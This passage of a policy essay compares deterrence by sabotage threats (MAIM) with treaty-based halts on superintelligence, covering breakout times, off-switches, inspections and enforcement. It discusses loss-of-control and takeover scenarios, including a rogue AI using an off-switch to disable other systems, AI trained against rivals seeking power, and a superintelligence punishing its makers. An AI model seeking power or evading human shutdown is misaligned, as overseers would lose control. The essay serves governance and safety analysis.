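Hendrycks and colleagues write that their standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", but even a short one might be hard to sustain. Five years of unrestricted research would improve efficiency 243-fold at the lower rate and nearly 7,800-fold at the higher one. Supporters of MAIM have set no date for moving from the standoff to joint development, and governments benefiting from ordinary AI might be in little hurry to move.

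A halt may need to last much longer because nobody knows how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last for decades in case it doesn't.

One objection is that AI could do the safety research itself and shorten the halt. Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to count on this. The first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem, more capable ones might already be dangerous, and researchers would have to rely on work from systems they could not yet trust. This is a fair reason to plan a long halt, but the halt could still end early if the research goes well.

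Could a halt last thirty years? If superintelligence would take 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods available at the start, then efficiency could improve by no more than

(10²⁸ / 10²⁴)^(1/30) ≈ 1.36

times a year. If it would take 10²⁶ FLOP, the most that the limit could survive is 1.17 times a year. Research restrictions would not have to be perfect, but they would have to hold progress far below the threefold rate for a generation. Without them, MIRI's limits would probably last no longer than MAIM.

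### What would a collapse leave behind?

If MAIM broke down, the race would resume close to the red line. Developers would have the latest algorithms, more chips than ever and AI systems already doing much of the research, so a recursion might begin within weeks. Rivals would also keep any hidden access they had gained to one another's computers, and might use it at once. But developers would have worked with steadily stronger systems during the standoff, and might have learned something about controlling the next one.

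A halt would leave AI further from superintelligence when it ended, but developers could use existing chips to close much of the gap quickly. Scher and colleagues considered this risk when they decided to let existing chips remain in use. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that wanted to race might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose most of the AI they already use. The draft therefore accepts a shorter breakout time and relies on inspections and enforcement to compensate.

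Unpublished advances are harder to account for. Companies already have some, presumably including what Anthropic removed from METR's report on its research. A halt would not erase what researchers know, and some would probably keep working in secret. Lorica relays a similar warning from Anthropic that if the first stage of training were limited, developers could use the time to find better ways to train.

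Suppose a halt ends after five years and a country runs a million H100s for eight months, enough for 10²⁸ FLOP. If research restrictions had held efficiency gains to 20% a year, the run would equal about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods available at the start of the halt. If a secret programme had kept tripling efficiency each year, it would equal 2.4 × 10³⁰, almost a hundred times as much. In either case, developers would go from legal runs of 10²⁴ FLOP to one 10,000 times larger, with no chance to study the systems in between. If gw is right about OpenAI, the company's jump in 2026 was a small example of what can happen when a developer combines delayed research with unused chips.

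A halt could also end because leaders wrongly suspected another country of running a secret project. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a hidden effort against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The longer a halt lasted, the more progress a cheater could have made, and the harder it would be for an honest government to prove that it had made no such progress.

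## Can the two strategies be combined?

Supporters of each strategy already borrow from the other. Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to lead to inspections, and MIRI's draft treaty allows attacks as a last resort. The proposed combinations differ mainly in when the threats begin and what a state would have to do to provoke an attack.

### Threats first, a treaty later

Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with spying and threats and let inspections follow, which they call an "organic pathway" to cooperation. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations.

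Barnett and Scher would rather avoid the standoff, but they describe a similar way out of it. In their account, a standoff is stable only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time,

and governments can agree to change all three. Suppose that detection takes two months, a response takes one and breakout takes two. The rival would finish a month before anyone could stop it. Inspections that cut detection to two weeks would reduce the total to a month and a half, which is fast enough. Dismantling half of the rival's chips would also work if it doubled the breakout time to four months. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could also ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, or delete AI systems able to automate AI research, though they think the deletion would be hard to verify. A standoff with enough of these agreements would differ little from a halt.

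However, fear of a rival's dominance would motivate most of these agreements, and that fear could fade while the danger of losing control remained. Barnett and Scher point out that even if the United States and China somehow convinced each other that neither would seek a decisive advantage, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. Threats might therefore lead governments to negotiate without persuading them to agree to a halt.

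### A treaty with force behind it

In his 2023 article, Yudkowsky wanted countries to agree to a moratorium first, and then be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if an outsider violated it. As Abecassis explains in an essay for MIRI, this assumes that states can see and interrupt some stage of AI progress early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's draft treaty later added complaints, inspections and sanctions to try before any attack.

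*Against racing to AGI* finds few concrete enforcement proposals that would sway a major power. It says penalties would probably have to be very strong and might have to apply even to small violations. Those two requirements are hard to meet together, because nobody would believe a threat to bomb an American data centre over forty unregistered chips. Members would therefore need minor penalties for minor violations and a believable way to increase them.

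Putting the treaty first also does not settle how to get the two most important countries, the United States and China, to sign. Scher and colleagues expect these two to bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and by sanctioning those who refuse, but no coalition could easily put the same pressure on the United States or China. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is that each would sign for fear of sabotage by the other.

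### Earlier red lines

Abecassis prefers earlier red lines, under which deterrence would prevent advanced AI development altogether. A state might warn its rivals not to build a chip factory without inspectors or gather more than a certain number of chips in one place. The state could see a violation months or years before anyone was close to superintelligence.

An early red line is easier to monitor, but a government may be less willing to fight over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. War would be more plausible, it argues, if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. It cites the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which the United States risked nuclear war to protect its position. A half-built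 chip factory would cause much less alarm, so the threat to attack is least believable early on, when there is the most time to carry it out.

Milder responses could partly solve this. A state could respond to an uninspected factory by refusing to sell it equipment, and save sabotage for a project much closer to recursion. Abecassis also recommends studying how to combine threats with inducements, such as credible promises to share the benefits of AI. Taiwan would remain a problem because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. A Chinese threat against chip factories there would look like part of the dispute over the island, whatever Beijing said about superintelligence.

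### Switches instead of attacks

Some proposals would let states stop a project without damaging it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) mention "joint off-switches" but give no design. States would first have to settle who could use one. If the United States and China both had to agree, the government that owned the dangerous project would refuse. Each would therefore need to be able to act alone, and to accept that the other might shut down a project by mistake.

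Suppose that each government has a 5% chance per year of wrongly switching off a harmless project. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

in one year and 64% over ten. Governments might tolerate this if the owner could restart the project after an inspection. A missile strike cannot be undone, so a switch would make false alarms much less dangerous. But a government might also use the switch in a war over Taiwan to cripple its enemy's AI, and fear of this could be enough to keep both sides from installing one.

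MIRI's "Off Switch" is a broader idea. Barnett and Scher use the term for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. A halt would follow if a legitimate authority pressed the switch. The switch could have several levels, so that the authority might stop large training runs without turning off existing systems, and a first version might cover only the United States. Barnett and Scher note that somebody could seize the switch to gain power, hackers could break into it, a rogue AI could use it to turn off other AI systems, or the authority could press it too late.

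The Off Switch is a promising compromise because people who disagree about whether the world needs a halt could still agree to build the means for one. Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop. Even if they are right, building the switch would be controversial, because governments would have to reveal where their chips are long before anyone decided to turn them off.

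### Two newer designs

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes that the superintelligence should punish whoever built it in violation of an agreement. Governments, companies and the public would declare in advance that anyone who gains from breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. Future AI systems would probably learn of this from their training data.

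A government considering cheating would have to think about what kind of superintelligence it might get. One that shared broad human values would recognise the treachery and might withhold the benefits or punish its makers. One with bad values would be a disaster for its makers anyway. The remaining possibility is a system that serves its makers and ignores everyone else's rules. Manheim thinks such a system would be untrustworthy, so building it would also be self-defeating.

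The punishment has to exceed the gain because the cheater may escape it. Let k be the chance that the system enforces the declaration, and let x be the extra penalty, beyond loss of the gain, as a multiple of the gain. On average, cheating pays if

x < (1 − k) / k.

If the system only took back the gain from cheating, a cheater would still gain on average unless enforcement was certain. The extra penalty must be at least as large as the gain if the chance of enforcement is 50%, and at least nine times as large if the chance is 10%.

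The argument is weakest for a system that serves only its makers, because an ambitious government would try to build one. Such a government might not share Manheim's doubts about that kind of system, and could try to remove the declaration from the training data. Asking a superintelligence to punish people would also give it a kind of authority that many supporters of a halt want to keep from AI. Manheim claims only that the declaration would shift incentives at least slightly, and that governments would still have to negotiate the actual rules. That seems fair, since the declaration would require few resources and could accompany any treaty.

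The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is far more ambitious. Its member states would place most of the world's frontier compute in a few remote sites supervised by an international organisation. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled heavy industry among countries that had recently been at war. The organisation would develop AI for its members and could cut off any that broke the rules. As a check on the organisation, a vote by about 30% of the members would be enough to shut down the compute, and individual states could attack the sites as a last resort.

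Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could block a response on its own. Here neither could, but fifteen members of a fifty-member organisation could switch off the world's most advanced AI. That would be a useful protection if somebody captured the organisation, but it is also a serious weakness because fifteen members could act for a bad reason.

Under the strategy, France, Britain and other European states would start the process by forming a coalition and warning that advanced AI development outside a cooperative framework could bring an escalating response. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, which give them some protection against retaliation. But it is hard to believe that either would attack American data centres, and a warning that nobody believes would do little to bring Washington into the organisation.

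### What each could add to the other

*Against racing to AGI* defends both deterrence and cooperation as alternatives to a race. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma that favours racing. Each state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The paper then argues that races are more dangerous than their supporters admit, that the winner may not be able to dominate anyone, and that deterrence and cooperation would make joint restraint safer. In the final version of the game, each state gets 5 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone and 1 if both race. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above one in three. The paper notes that only the order of the payoffs matters, so this threshold is just an illustration.

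The paper also explains why a combination could achieve more than its parts. Deterrence may give researchers and governments more time to make AI safe, and cooperation may help them achieve more each year. Suppose they have a 5% chance per year of solving the main safety problems without cooperation and 10% with it. The table shows their chance of success before superintelligence arrives, assuming it arrives in three years without deterrence and eight years with deterrence.

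| | Three years | Eight years |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 14% | 34% |
| Cooperation | 27% | 57% |

In this example, deterrence alone adds about 19 percentage points to the chance of success, and cooperation alone adds 13. Together they add 43, more than the sum, because each extra year adds more when states cooperate. But deterrence could make states too hostile to work together. If hostility reduced the chance of success to 3% a year, eight years would give only a 22% chance, less than three years of cooperation would give.

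*Against racing to AGI* strongly recommends cooperation but is undecided about deterrence. One concern is that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it, and someone important may not know about it. Another is that a long standoff might encourage countries to train AI systems to defeat a foreign enemy, which could make those systems more likely to seek power. The paper accepts that countries would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much a standoff would add to this risk. It finds the case for deterrence stronger if there is good evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is imminent.

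This ranking seems reasonable, since a failed attempt at cooperation is usually less dangerous than a failed threat. But it does not show that cooperation could begin without pressure, and Hendrycks and Khoja deny that it could.

### Where the parts conflict

Deterrence only works if foreign governments can disrupt AI projects, but those projects must still be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a dangerous model. A halt makes theft even more worrying, because someone could secretly keep training the stolen model.

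It may help to separate protection against theft from protection against shutdown. A developer could guard its model weights closely and still let other states shut down the site. Inspectors or a joint switch could then replace the weak security that MAIM relies on, but states would have to agree to these measures first.

Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that states will run out of sabotage methods, because each attack uses one up and the victim then improves its defences. A government that sabotages a project early to show that it is serious may therefore have fewer methods left to threaten with when negotiations begin.

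An attack might end the negotiations. Israel bombed Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold nuclear talks in Oman, and the talks did not take place. Covert sabotage may do less damage to diplomacy. Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers in 2015, five years after the Stuxnet sabotage of its nuclear program came to light. Heavy sanctions gave Iran other reasons to agree, and neither case involved two nuclear powers. The comparison still suggests that a state that wants a treaty should avoid open attacks during negotiations. However, covert sabotage is less useful as a warning.

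A state that can sabotage its rival whenever it likes may see no need for a treaty. It could disrupt the rival's project while continuing its own, particularly if the rival had little chance of striking back. Threats are therefore more likely to lead to a bargain if both sides are vulnerable. If Arnold is right that China can see into American projects much better than the United States can see into Chinese ones, Beijing might be reluctant to give up that advantage by accepting inspections at home.

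Threats could also make a treaty harder to defend at home. A president who admitted Chinese inspectors after Beijing threatened American data centres would face accusations of giving in to blackmail, and Chinese leaders would face a similar problem. Leaders sometimes avoid this by making concessions in secret. In 1962 President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey to help settle the Cuban missile crisis, and the promise stayed secret for years. Governments could convey red lines privately too, but they could hardly keep large inspections secret for long, and a threat that only a few officials know about will not restrain companies or persuade the public that the danger is real.

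### One route from spying to a halt

If Washington and Beijing tried to move from threats to a halt, they might start with mutual espionage. Each would look for the other's largest projects and try to learn how much of the research AI was doing. To go further, both would need to be able to recognise a project that would worry them. If only one could, the other might miss a recursion or mistake ordinary research for one. The two governments could reduce this risk by announcing major training runs through the incident channel they agreed to in September 2026, though neither would have to believe the announcements.

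With **declared red lines**, each government tells the other that it would disrupt a fully autonomous research programme, and that it expects the same treatment if it starts one. Each must believe the other's threat and control its own companies well enough to keep them from crossing the line. If a government doubts the threat, it may let its companies move gradually towards such a programme. The rival then has to carry out an attack that it may have hoped to avoid, or show that its threat was empty.

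Suppose the red lines hold, but false alarms keep bringing the two sides close to a clash, so they negotiate inspections. A government will let inspectors in only if it fears sabotage more than what they might learn, including information that would help an attacker, and if it trusts that a clean result will protect the site. If it refuses, the other side should probably offer a narrower check, such as counting chips without looking at code. An attack at this point could end the talks and leave both sides relying on spies again.

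A **cap on training** would require both countries to give up more, including work that is not yet a recursion. They could begin with a high limit. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so it might be fairly easy to accept, but it is a hundred times MIRI's limit. As algorithms improved, governments would have to lower the cap or restrict research. To agree to a cap, leaders must take loss of control seriously or at least prefer a stable balance to a race, and China must not expect the cap to keep it permanently behind. If the two countries can't agree on a number, the inspections could continue and make MAIM safer, although superintelligence would still come closer.

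The last step is **a halt with agreed enforcement**. The two countries lower the cap, restrict research, bring in other states and settle in advance how members may respond to a violation. Each must accept that the rules apply to its own projects and be confident that the other did not start a secret one during the standoff. The standoff makes that confidence harder to achieve, because both sides have spent years hiding their access to each other's computers and neither can easily prove that it has given up that access. Political will may be the larger obstacle, and Scher and colleagues still described it as lacking when they published their agreement in July 2026. If this step fails, a weaker cap might survive for a while, but both countries would keep large stocks of chips and could resume the race quickly.

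Four moves separate mutual espionage from a halt. If each had a 70% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing the whole route would be

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%.

Threats can make one step towards a halt more likely but another less likely. Suppose that without threats, governments have a 50% chance of agreeing on inspections, then a 70% chance of moving from inspections to a cap, and a 70% chance of moving from a cap to a halt. The chance of all three is about 25%. If threats raised the first figure to 70% but caused enough bitterness to lower the other two to 55%, the total would fall to about 21%. These figures are invented, but they show that threats could get inspectors into data centres and still make a halt less likely.
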